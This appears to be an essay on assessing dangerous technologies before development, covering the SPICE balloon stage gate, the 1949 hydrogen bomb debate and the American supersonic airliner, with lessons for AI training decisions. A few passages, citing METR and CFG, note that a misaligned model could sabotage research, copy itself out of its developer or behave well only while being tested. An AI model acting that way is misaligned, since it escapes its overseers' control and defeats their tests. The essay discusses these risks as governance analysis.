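# Deciding whether to build: assessment of dangerous technologies before development, and what it offers for AI capabilities

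## What it means to assess a technology before it is built

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform a public decision about it. It is often only advisory, so the parliament or ministry that reads the study is free to disregard it. A go/no-go assessment is a narrower kind of review, whose result is meant to decide whether a project starts or continues. Governments, research funders and companies have tried both on dangerous technologies, sometimes before anyone had a working device, and some researchers now want the same for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

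### The SPICE stage gate

In 2011 a group of British scientists planned to fly a balloon one kilometre up and pump about two bathtubs of water to it through a hose. The test was part of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a publicly funded project on cooling the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose behaved in the wind, because a real system would have to reach 20 kilometres. Owen (2014) recalls in *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris* that university ethics reviews let the test through with little or no comment.

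The research councils funding SPICE still made the balloon test subject to a stage gate, a point at which a project must meet stated criteria before it gets money or permission for the next step. Companies use stage gates in product development to release investment in phases. At each gate they decide whether to continue, stop or redesign, usually based on technical feasibility, market potential and risk. The councils needed different criteria, and Richard Owen, an environmental scientist who worked with them, drafted five after a meeting in late 2010 at which funders, engineers and social scientists had struggled to agree. The test had to be safe, and it had to comply with the relevant regulations. The team had to explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders. It had to describe where the research might lead and have a way to revisit that description as knowledge grew. It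 also had to have a way of finding out what the public and interested groups thought of those possible uses.

Two social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and an adviser to an environmental group interviewed the team as a panel on 15 June 2011. The panel could recommend a pass, a pass pending further information, or a fail on each criterion, and the councils would then decide. Macnaghten (2023), who chaired the panel, reports in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* that safety and regulation passed and the other three criteria "passed pending". The panel also had a report on public workshops run by Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues and described in their 2013 paper, *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*. The workshops brought together 32 people in three British cities, and each lasted a day and a half. Almost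 all the participants were willing to let the balloon fly, but very few were comfortable with the technology it was for.

The dispute was about what the panel should judge. The test's own physical risks were trivial, and a report on the governance of such research, published later in 2011, proposed sorting experiments by the size of their environmental effects, which would have classed the balloon as harmless. Owen thinks sorting by risk misses what people objected to, because this sort of research has a declared purpose and nobody can separate the test from it. A decent reply is that aircraft able to carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere already exist, so the balloon would not have made anything newly possible. Matthew Watson, the project's leader, made this reply in *Testbed news* (2012), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, but admitted that even a harmless demonstration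 felt "somewhat premature" to him.

The councils postponed the test on 26 September 2011, the same day they received a letter from more than 50 campaign groups demanding its cancellation. Watson then learned that one of the mentors at the funding workshop had filed a patent application on the delivery system shortly before the workshop, listing two SPICE scientists as inventors. In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, but the desk and laboratory work continued.

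The gate had two procedural weaknesses. The first was the wording of the verdict. A panel member interviewed for *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) remembered agreeing that failing a single criterion would mean failing the whole test, which created some pressure to write "pass pending" instead of "fail". The scientists apparently took this to mean they had passed and only had paperwork left to complete, and in mid-September their universities announced that the balloon would fly within months. The second weakness was timing. At the start of the meeting, the councils had ruled out any discussion of whether they should have funded SPICE at all. Macnaghten and Owen later wrote in *Nature* that the framework "should have been in place before the project's conception". Watson quoted this passage and largely agreed with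 it in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Good governance for geoengineering* (2011).

### Where the decisions fall in an AI model's life

The SPICE gate came well before anyone could build a 20-kilometre spraying system but more than a year after the workshop that chose the project, so whether it was early depends on which decision is meant. An assessment is *pre-development* if it comes before the work that creates the capability, and *pre-deployment* if it comes after a system exists but before its makers release or use it.

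The distinction matters more for an AI model than it did for a hose. Developers choose data for the model to learn from and goals for the training to reward, rather than writing its abilities line by line. They then run the training, which produces the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines how it behaves. Staff usually work with the model before the public does. The table shows what can be decided at each point and what a refusal at that point would be too late to prevent.

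| Stage | What is open to decision | What a refusal here comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data and goals | What the model learns from and what training rewards | Nothing, since no model exists |
| Training | Whether to start, continue or stop the run | Once the run is under way: theft of the weights so far, and misbehaviour during the run |
| Internal use | Which staff may use the model, and for what | Theft of the finished weights, and misbehaviour during training |
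| Release | Whether outsiders get access | All of the above, plus misuse by staff and misbehaviour during internal use |

Pre-development assessment covers the choice of data and goals and the decision to start the training run. Most existing tests come after these decisions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers check models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies use the results to decide on safeguards and further development under their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards or a halt.

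METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, argues that testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger the customer, such as cars and toys, but not powerful AI, which can cause harm before it is released. A thief can copy an unreleased model's weights, or an employee can misuse the model in secret. A model with goals its makers did not intend could sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company while staff are using it, or possibly during training. A test just before release may come too late to prevent these harms. METR adds that withdrawing a model from the public ends misuse by outsiders, and stopping internal use ends the risks of that use, but a company that stops training must still guard the weights it holds.

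The part about theft seems to me the hardest to dispute, because it requires only that the file exists and is worth stealing, whatever the model's goals are.

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives further reasons for deciding earlier. Testers may miss abilities that only show up in real use. Outsiders can strip a model's safeguards with a little extra training, for as little as 200 dollars, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well during it. But abilities that surface after release are as much a reason to monitor models in use as to vet them before training. CFG nonetheless wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to demand safety guarantees before development begins. METR's milder proposals are to forecast capabilities, test earlier, secure the weights before building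 anything stronger, and keep the release tests.

Deciding earlier means deciding with less evidence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a standard test on an early-stage model may reveal little until the developer has trained it further. Before training starts, there is no model to test, so assessors have only forecasts and the record of earlier models.

### The Collingridge dilemma

This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that a technology is easiest to control early, when nobody knows enough about its social harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

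The effects of a young technology are hard to know because it is still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that they become evident only as people build the technology into products and spread those products through the economy. The later difficulty is what Collingridge called entrenchment, which can reinforce itself. In one of his examples, energy planners who fear shortages forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast then looks correct, and building more power stations looks safer than investing in efficiency.

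Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct, rather than better predictions. His advice is more about which options to have in the first place than about how to choose among them when the odds are unknown, which is what formal decision rules cover. A good option has a low *control cost*, the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be a mistake. It also lets people discover the mistake quickly and leaves them not much worse off than the right choice would have. Where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, such as many small units instead of a few huge ones, so that less money is lost if they fail. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he looked for them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle,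 among other cases. He thought societies should avoid decisions that nobody can take in small steps.

Together with METR's point about the weights, this implies that training calls for more caution than release, since a company can undo a release more fully than a training run. A developer would come closest to following Collingridge if it enlarged its models in modest steps and tested each one before starting the next. But he also saw competition as an obstacle, because rival firms or states can become so committed to one approach that they compete only on speed and stop considering alternatives. Genus and Stirling add that he wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but didn't explain how to identify them beforehand or how they would get any real influence.

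They remark that people who must decide early may avoid a big mistake by knowing about a class of similar decisions, even when nobody yet has operational knowledge of the technology itself. This is a reason to look at history.

### Four questions to put to each case

We can compare SPICE with nine larger cases by asking four questions about each. The larger cases range from the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, which began in 1949, to AI companies' training decisions in late 2026.

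The SPICE panel assessed the balloon test but could only make recommendations. The research councils could make a binding decision because they were holding back the money for the test. Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer in charge of the balloon work, said "It's their money" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*.

The amount already spent on a technology is a rough measure of how entrenched it is. The part of SPICE that contained the balloon test accounted for about £500,000 of a £1.6 million grant, and the team could drop the test while keeping the rest. In Collingridge's terms, the cost of control was low. But a patent application and a publicly announced launch are commitments too, and SPICE had both before the councils postponed the test.

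Those in charge may follow an assessment's advice, ignore it, or follow it for a while. The councils accepted the panel's call for more work, but the panel never met again to judge whether the team had done it.

Refusing to build a technology does less good if a rival builds it anyway. None of the five SPICE criteria covered this. Hunt thought geoengineering was so cheap that somebody would eventually use it, with or without international agreement, and he saw this as a reason to do the research first.

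What became of the advice is the hardest of these to establish, because a project can end for several reasons at once. Pidgeon and colleagues attribute the end of the balloon test mainly to the patent. Watson gave three reasons: there were no international rules for such experiments, the patent application created a possible conflict of interest, and any further delay would have left the test with no value to the project. Hunt said that the funder had never given the go-ahead and that the team had "had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, a climate scientist at Exeter, said that the team had never passed the gate, which he considered reason enough to postpone. The accounts also disagree on the date. Pidgeon and colleagues put the cancellation in June 2012 and Murphy and colleagues in October, while Watson's statement is from 16 May.

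Official statements that cite an assessment are also weak evidence that it changed the decision. Murphy and colleagues found that the September 2011 press release cited the stage-gate review as evidence that the team was acting responsibly in going ahead with the test, and that the funder later cited the same policy of responsible innovation to justify calling it off.

Dates and stated plans are better evidence. Before the postponement, the team planned to fly the balloon in October 2011. The funder attributed the delay to its panel's advice, and Watson confirmed in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed delay* (2011) that the panel had recommended it and that his team agreed. Press criticism had been building since August, so the panel may not have been the only cause, but it fairly clearly contributed to the delay. It contributed less directly to the cancellation. According to Owen, Watson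 heard about the patent during the discussions over the unmet criteria. If the panel had approved the test outright in June, the balloon would probably have flown before the patent became an issue.

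## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

The earliest of the larger cases took about three months, and the assessors were overruled. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Harry Truman announced it on 23 September. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss wrote to his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the five-person body that ran the American nuclear programme, calling for a "quantum jump". He meant the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. At Strauss's request, the AEC referred the question to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

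The assessment came before development, since nobody had a workable design, but research was already under way. Physicists had been studying the idea since 1942, when better calculations removed an early fear that the explosion would ignite the Earth's light elements. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the decision, notes that the committee had supported slow work on the Super since early 1947. Strauss wanted a crash programme instead.

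Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. On Saturday the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi were still inclined to go ahead, according to the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, opposed the weapon on moral grounds from the start and seems to have persuaded Oppenheimer, who nine days before the report had thought it would be folly to oppose the Super. By Sunday no member present would endorse the crash programme.

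### The committee's report

The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It declined to give odds for any particular design. Further theory could help but could not settle whether a design would work, and experiments short of a full test would add little. There was therefore no natural point between studying the bomb and building one at which to decide whether to continue.

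Once a bomb could ignite deuterium, its makers could enlarge the explosion by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The committee expected a bomb that an aircraft could carry to have some hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs, and a ship could deliver a larger one. The committee could not say whether the Super would cause more destruction per dollar than atomic bombs.

In December, Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee, compared the Super with the atomic bombs that could be made in its place. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. He thought thirty atomic bombs would do as well against any realistic target. Each Super would take material and reactor time that could make about eight atomic bombs, and after allowing for other costs he estimated its advantage at two or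 three times per unit of area. The committee's report also asked for more fissile material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, so it was not arguing for disarmament.

### Two answers to a rival

The members agreed that the United States should not start an all-out effort to build the Super, but disagreed about how firmly it should commit itself not to build one. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge, signed a majority annex calling for an unconditional commitment. They thought the Super might become "a weapon of genocide", and that its dangers to humanity outweighed any military gain. They wrote that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparable reprisal if the Soviets used a Super. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

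Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because a country could not be sure its weapon worked without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Fermi explained that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

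The majority's policy did not depend on what Moscow did, so it required no trust in the Soviet government. It assumed that atomic bombs would be enough against an enemy with hydrogen bombs. Fermi and Rabi tied American restraint to a Soviet promise, so a refusal or a detected test would free the United States to build. Their plan depended on detecting a breach and having time to catch up.

Neither annex was fully worked out. Like the majority, Fermi and Rabi considered atomic bombs adequate for retaliation. Galison and Bernstein ask why a Soviet Super would then have made an American one necessary, which Fermi and Rabi never explained. The majority wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", but in the next sentence wrote that nobody should demonstrate one until world opinion had changed. At the 1954 hearing, in an exchange printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, Oppenheimer said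 the committee had told the commissioners that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, but he then had to concede that the majority's annex contained the word "never".

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two, and its November memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), gave the views of both sides. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against development "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the bomb if that failed. Dean objected that announcing a renunciation could give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

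Smyth, a physicist, made the argument closest to Collingridge's. He pointed out that a decision not to build is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, and he wanted an early review if new talks on international control failed. Reversibility is a good reason to wait only if the country that waits could survive its rival's lead, and according to the memorandum, the Soviets could probably develop the bomb in about the time the Americans would need.

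### Why the advice lost

Truman referred the question to a three-man committee of the National Security Council: Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and afterwards asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm "by example". The Soviet Union had already rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant gave solid reasons for expecting the Soviets to follow an American example. The Fermi-Rabi pledge did not depend on the Soviets doing so, but Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied it.

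The military case was simpler. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. Strauss, in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), added that moral grounds were unlikely to dissuade "a government of atheists". Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote in a 5,000-word brief to Truman that he saw no moral difference between one Super and the 143 atomic bombs that could destroy the same area.

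Secrecy helped the bomb's supporters. On 19 November, after a newspaper reported a senator's slip on television, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from speaking publicly about the Super. Committee members had gone home after their meeting, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the other side. Oppenheimer saw Acheson privately but gave up his plan to appeal to Truman. Even within the government, people lacked basic facts. George Kennan, head of policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had.

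Congress was pressing Truman to decide quickly. In January 1950 McMahon warned him that a member of McMahon's committee might raise the matter on the floor unless the president backed the project, and press reports were multiplying. By the end of the month Smyth and Pike were wavering. When the three-man committee held its second and last meeting, on 31 January, Johnson felt that "every hour counted", and they took their recommendation to Truman the same day, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nodded, and Truman said there was no choice. The majority annex contained a reply to that argument, but when Lilienthal began to state his reservations, Truman cut him short.

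In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one. Formally, the order was to determine whether the weapon was feasible. The three-man committee had asked whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions", a phrase quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategic review that Truman ordered at the same time. But Johnson had objected to a paragraph that kept the later decisions open, so Acheson dropped it. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. The committee had warned that only building and firing the weapon could prove it feasible, so a feasibility programme was always likely to become a weapons programme.

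### The design of 1951 and the tests

Seven months after the order, Los Alamos reported in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) that it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible or economically sensible. Calculations that year by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam made the original design look hopeless. In 1951, Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller found a different design, which used radiation from an atomic bomb to strongly compress the fusion fuel.

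This design removed most of the technical case against the bomb and much of the remaining opposition. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had campaigned against the Super, began consulting on it. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* (1952), acting defence secretary William Foster asked for a fresh look at the effort because recent advances were so significant.

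The United States set off its first thermonuclear device, which was the size of a house, on 1 November 1952. In March 1954 it tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry, with a yield of 15 megatons, more than a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both tests fell within the committee's five-year forecast. The forecast was right even though the design the committee had in mind never worked, which is a reason to give odds on a whole line of research instead of on one design. The committee's doubts about cost proved less accurate, since the new design was comparatively cheap.

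The committee had also warned about world opinion. Fallout from the March 1954 test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them, and protests followed in many countries. President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the world would think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He considered a moratorium on tests, but dropped the idea in June when his defence and atomic energy advisers opposed it.

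The Soviet Union announced a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, but the device mixed fission and fusion and was not of the new American type. The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in November 1955, twenty months after the American one.

### Bush's proposal to hold off the first test

There was one more attempt to stop short of a working weapon. In 1952 Acheson convened a panel on disarmament that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military science during the war. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record Bush suggesting on 6 May that the United States offer not to test an H-bomb if the Soviets gave the same assurance. The United States would be able to tell whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting their territory.

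Bush's offer was narrower than the Fermi-Rabi pledge because it covered only the test, not laboratory work. The United States would also have given up less by making the offer before November than after, when it would have already demonstrated its lead. The panel came to favour a ban on all thermonuclear tests, but found no support in Washington. Bush took the case as far as Acheson, who would not change the plan. Accounts differ on whether Truman was willing to delay the test for any reason. Galison and Bernstein write that he tried to postpone it until after the November election, but gave up when AEC advisers called even a short delay too wasteful. Bundy writes that Truman rejected the idea because it would let politics affect national security.

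### Was there a missed opportunity?

Bundy thought Truman decided correctly on the issue as his advisers presented it, but that they presented it badly. In Bundy's view, the Fermi-Rabi pledge was close to a workable ban on thermonuclear tests, and nobody put such a choice to the president. Bundy was not a detached observer, since he had been the 1952 panel's secretary and later became a friend of Oppenheimer. He also overstates the point a little. In its memorandum to Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission mentioned in one sentence that two advisers would make American restraint conditional on a Soviet pledge, and it described the plan by Dean and Strauss to try diplomacy first. But Truman never received a staff study of how a ban might work.

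Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that waiting would have been safe. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged that the advisory committee's opposition was basically correct. He thought that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to match the Soviet programme, and their far larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them meanwhile. Two weeks after their first thermonuclear test, the Americans set off a pure fission bomb that some of its designers had seen as a possible substitute for the Super. It was forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which supports York's argument.

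A weak point in York's timetable is its assumption that Americans who started late would still have found the Teller-Ulam design of 1951 in time. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the idea had come through "a series of accidents" and that nobody could have predicted when. If so, a late start would have needed the same luck. Teller thought the idea grew naturally out of earlier work, which would make a late start safer. Each man's view also suited his side of the quarrel over whether Oppenheimer had delayed the bomb. A ban only on tests would have reduced this risk, because theoretical work could have continued. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that no president could have survived politically if the United States had chosen to hold back and the Soviets had then tested first.

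It is unclear whether Stalin would have agreed. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear project, writes that it was already "a crash program" before the talks on international control began in 1946, and Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation over the hydrogen bomb. This evidence counts more against the majority's hope of leading by example than against a conditional offer, because a Soviet refusal would have delayed the Americans only a little and they could have detected a Soviet test.

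The first American test may have helped the Soviets. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that the test's fallout could have revealed that the fuel had burned under strong compression, the essential secret of the 1951 design. The British learned this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which proves that the method was possible but not that Soviet scientists used it in 1952. If they did, the delay Bush proposed would have slowed the Soviet program even without an agreement.

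Galison and Bernstein decline to pursue York's alternative history. They call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his own leanings, his trust in Acheson and his concern about Congress and the public. They doubt that the physicists' arguments on either side were decisive. But in a poll they cite, taken around the time of the announcement, respondents supported the bomb by 73 per cent to 18, yet about half would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviets before deciding. An unconditional refusal to build the bomb probably never had a chance, but a conditional one was not obviously hopeless at home. The Soviets were unlikely to agree to it, though finding out would have been easy.

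Those who gave the advice suffered for it. Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer, Conant or DuBridge when their terms ended in 1952. Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb was one of the charges against him in 1954, when the AEC declared him a security risk.

### What the comparison can show about AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds the analogy useful even where the technologies differ. The analogy provides concepts for thinking about rivals, warnings from past failures, and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. It is much weaker as a template for policy, because AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. The hydrogen bomb's assessors faced an easier question in one respect,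 since they knew of no peaceful use that would be lost by not building it.

For a pledge like Fermi and Rabi's, the most important difference between AI and the hydrogen bomb is how easily a violation can be detected. Their plan needed no inspectors because a bomb had to be tested and a test left traces in the air. A training run leaves no such trace, and the resulting model is software that its owner can copy. However, some of the work Hatz reviews suggests that monitoring the specialised chips used for training could make the problem about as manageable as nuclear verification has been. A pledge not to train certain models would therefore need a monitoring system before it could be as safe as Fermi and Rabi thought theirs was.

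Hatz cites other researchers' warnings that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that one case is a weak basis for general rules. In 1949 a committee advised against building the hydrogen bomb, but the US government built it, and so did the Soviet Union. These events fit Truman's view that the race was unavoidable and Bundy's view that nobody tried to avoid it equally well.

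## The American supersonic airliner, 1963 to 1971

In this case too, a president overruled his scientific advisers, but Congress then stopped the project, while rivals abroad finished theirs. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound. Britain and France had agreed seven months earlier to build their own, Concorde. Pan American, the leading American overseas airline, had just taken options on six. Najeeb Halaby, head of the federal aviation agency (FAA), had told Kennedy that the United States would lose more than 50,000 jobs if Concorde succeeded, according to Horwitch's study of Concorde's influence on the American programme. *Going Nowhere Fast*, an article in Invention & Technology, quotes Kennedy as saying in private, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle."

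### Kennedy's three conditions

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang called a sonic boom. The boom reaches everyone in a strip tens of miles wide under the whole supersonic part of the route.

Kennedy's proposal to Congress gave three grounds for redirecting or ending the project: technical problems that engineers could not overcome, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. People in the government already worried about all three. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used, had found "no economic justification for an SST program", according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter on the scientists' role in the affair from the 1970s book *Advice and Dissent*.

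The conditions resembled the SPICE criteria, but the FAA, which ran the project, was also its main promoter. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed an outside committee, but it could only advise. Its chairman, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, doubted that the design work would "ever lead to a profitable airplane". According to the National Archives' *What Happened to the American SST?* (2017), the committee found that none of the manufacturers' proposals met the economic and technical standards, and recommended paying for more studies. A year later the committee still thought the project very risky, and recommended extending the contracts by 18 months.

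Also in 1964, the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot of extra air pressure, less than Kennedy's proposal allowed the airliner. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate such booms. But more than 15,000 people had complained, and claims for broken glass and plaster led to $218,000 in payments.

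Boeing won the airframe contract with a design whose wings swung back for supersonic flight, but by 1968 it had found that the machinery to move them was too heavy. The remaining options were a less economical plane, a larger plane with a louder boom, or cancellation. The FAA chose the larger plane. An official had already told the New York Times in 1966, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

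| | Kennedy's objective, 1963 | Boeing's later design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Boom while cruising | Under 1.5 pounds per square foot | 2 pounds per square foot |
| Boom while accelerating | Under 2 pounds per square foot | 3.5 pounds per square foot |
| Engine noise | No more than existing international jets | Far more than any modern jet, measured to the side of the runway |
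| Running costs | Comparable to ordinary jets | About twice the fuel per seat-mile of a Boeing 747 |

Kennedy's proposal had compared a sonic boom of 2.5 pounds per square foot to thunder at close range. The project continued because the FAA loosened the project's specifications whenever Boeing failed to meet them.

### The reviews of 1969

When President Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, the programme had run for almost six years without producing an aircraft. He ordered two reviews.

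A committee of senior officials carried out one of the reviews, dividing the work among several panels. The panel on trade thought Concorde's own viability "very much in doubt", which weakened the original reason for the project. It also expected an American SST to worsen the balance of payments, because filling the planes would mean more Americans spending money abroad. Another panel seriously doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets. The environmental panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people under the flight path would find the sonic boom intolerable, and it expected lawsuits over airport noise. It also said that water vapour from the exhaust might affect the upper atmosphere and the weather. The panel on the aerospace industry expected the programme to have only a small effect on the industry.

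The other review came from outside experts. The appeals judge David Bazelon (1971) recounted in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr* that Nixon had asked his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, for an "independent assessment". DuBridge, who had signed the majority annex against the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier, convened a panel under Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee. The panel recommended "the termination of the development contracts" and an end to government support for the prototypes.

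On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that he would go ahead with the SST because he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". His transportation secretary promised that the plane would not fly at supersonic speed over the country. Nixon may not have taken the promise very seriously, since a year later he told schoolchildren that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half, which would require supersonic flight over land.

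All three of Kennedy's grounds for stopping now applied, according to *The Supersonic Transport*. The government argued in its defence that the Garwin report was only one of several reviews and that others had favoured continuing. Airlines and aeronautical experts had sent more favourable analyses of particular aspects, but both of the broad reviews that Nixon had ordered were strongly unfavourable.

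DuBridge wrote in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". In April 1970 he told Senator William Proxmire, the project's leading opponent, that he now shared the president's faith that American industry would solve the problems. He said "I am a soldier" when a congressman asked him about the change.

### Garwin's testimony and the lawsuit

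The White House tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss obtained the officials' papers in time for the votes in late 1969, but Congress approved the funding by about as wide a margin as before. The White House refused to give Reuss the Garwin report.

But DuBridge had mentioned the report in public, and in 1970 several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He told them that the SST would produce 125 decibels of airport noise, as much as 50 jumbo jets taking off together if each met the 108-decibel limit for ordinary aircraft. He was right that a 17-decibel difference means 50 times the sound power, although a listener would judge the SST only about three times as loud as one such jet. The Department of Transportation disputed the comparison, but its own technical witnesses agreed with Garwin.

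The ozone question came up later than the others. Russell Train, who had sat on the officials' committee and now chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May 1970 that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners could eventually raise the water content of the stratosphere by 50 to 100 per cent. The water would destroy some of the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Train wanted scientists to understand these effects thoroughly before any country introduced such aircraft in large numbers. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston pointed to the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust as another threat to ozone, and they soon looked more serious than the water that the reviewers of 1969 had suspected.

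Gary Soucie, the executive director of Friends of the Earth, and another environmentalist sued for the Garwin report under the Freedom of Information Act. A district judge dismissed the case, holding that the report belonged to the president. On 13 April 1971 the appeals court disagreed. It ruled that DuBridge's office was an agency, and its records were covered by the act, because the office had its own duty to evaluate federal science programmes. The court did not order the report's release, but told the lower court to consider whether any of the act's exemptions applied.

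The government released the report by Garwin's panel on 17 August. DuBridge's successor, Edward David, explained in a letter printed in Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971) that he wanted to dispel the impression that officials were hiding facts. Congress had already ended the programme by then, so the text of the report came too late to change any votes, although Garwin's testimony could have done so.

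### The votes of 1971

The House of Representatives came within four votes of rejecting funding for the airliner in May 1970, and the Senate rejected it that December by 52 to 41. A stopgap law kept the programme going until 31 March 1971 (Eno Center for Transportation, *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act*, 2023).

On 18 March the House voted 217 to 204 for an amendment to stop the funding, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress*, and confirmed the decision later that day by 215 to 204. The amendment removed $134 million for the prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971). Six days later the Senate rejected an attempt to restore the money by 51 votes to 46.

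The government had spent nearly $1 billion, and no prototype had flown. TIME's *Half a Wing for the SST* reported that Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers, dispersed its designers and closed the Seattle factory where it had been working on the prototype. On 12 May the House reversed itself and voted 201 to 195 to revive the funding. A week later the Senate voted 58 to 37 to strike out the revived $85.3 million, according to Voteview, and the programme ended.

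### Why Congress stopped it

The expert findings alone cannot explain the cancellation, because Congress had most of them in late 1969 and still voted to fund the project. Congress's own reviews had not stopped it either. The programme's director boasted in a speech kept by the U.S. Department of Transportation that 24 congressional committees had studied and endorsed it.

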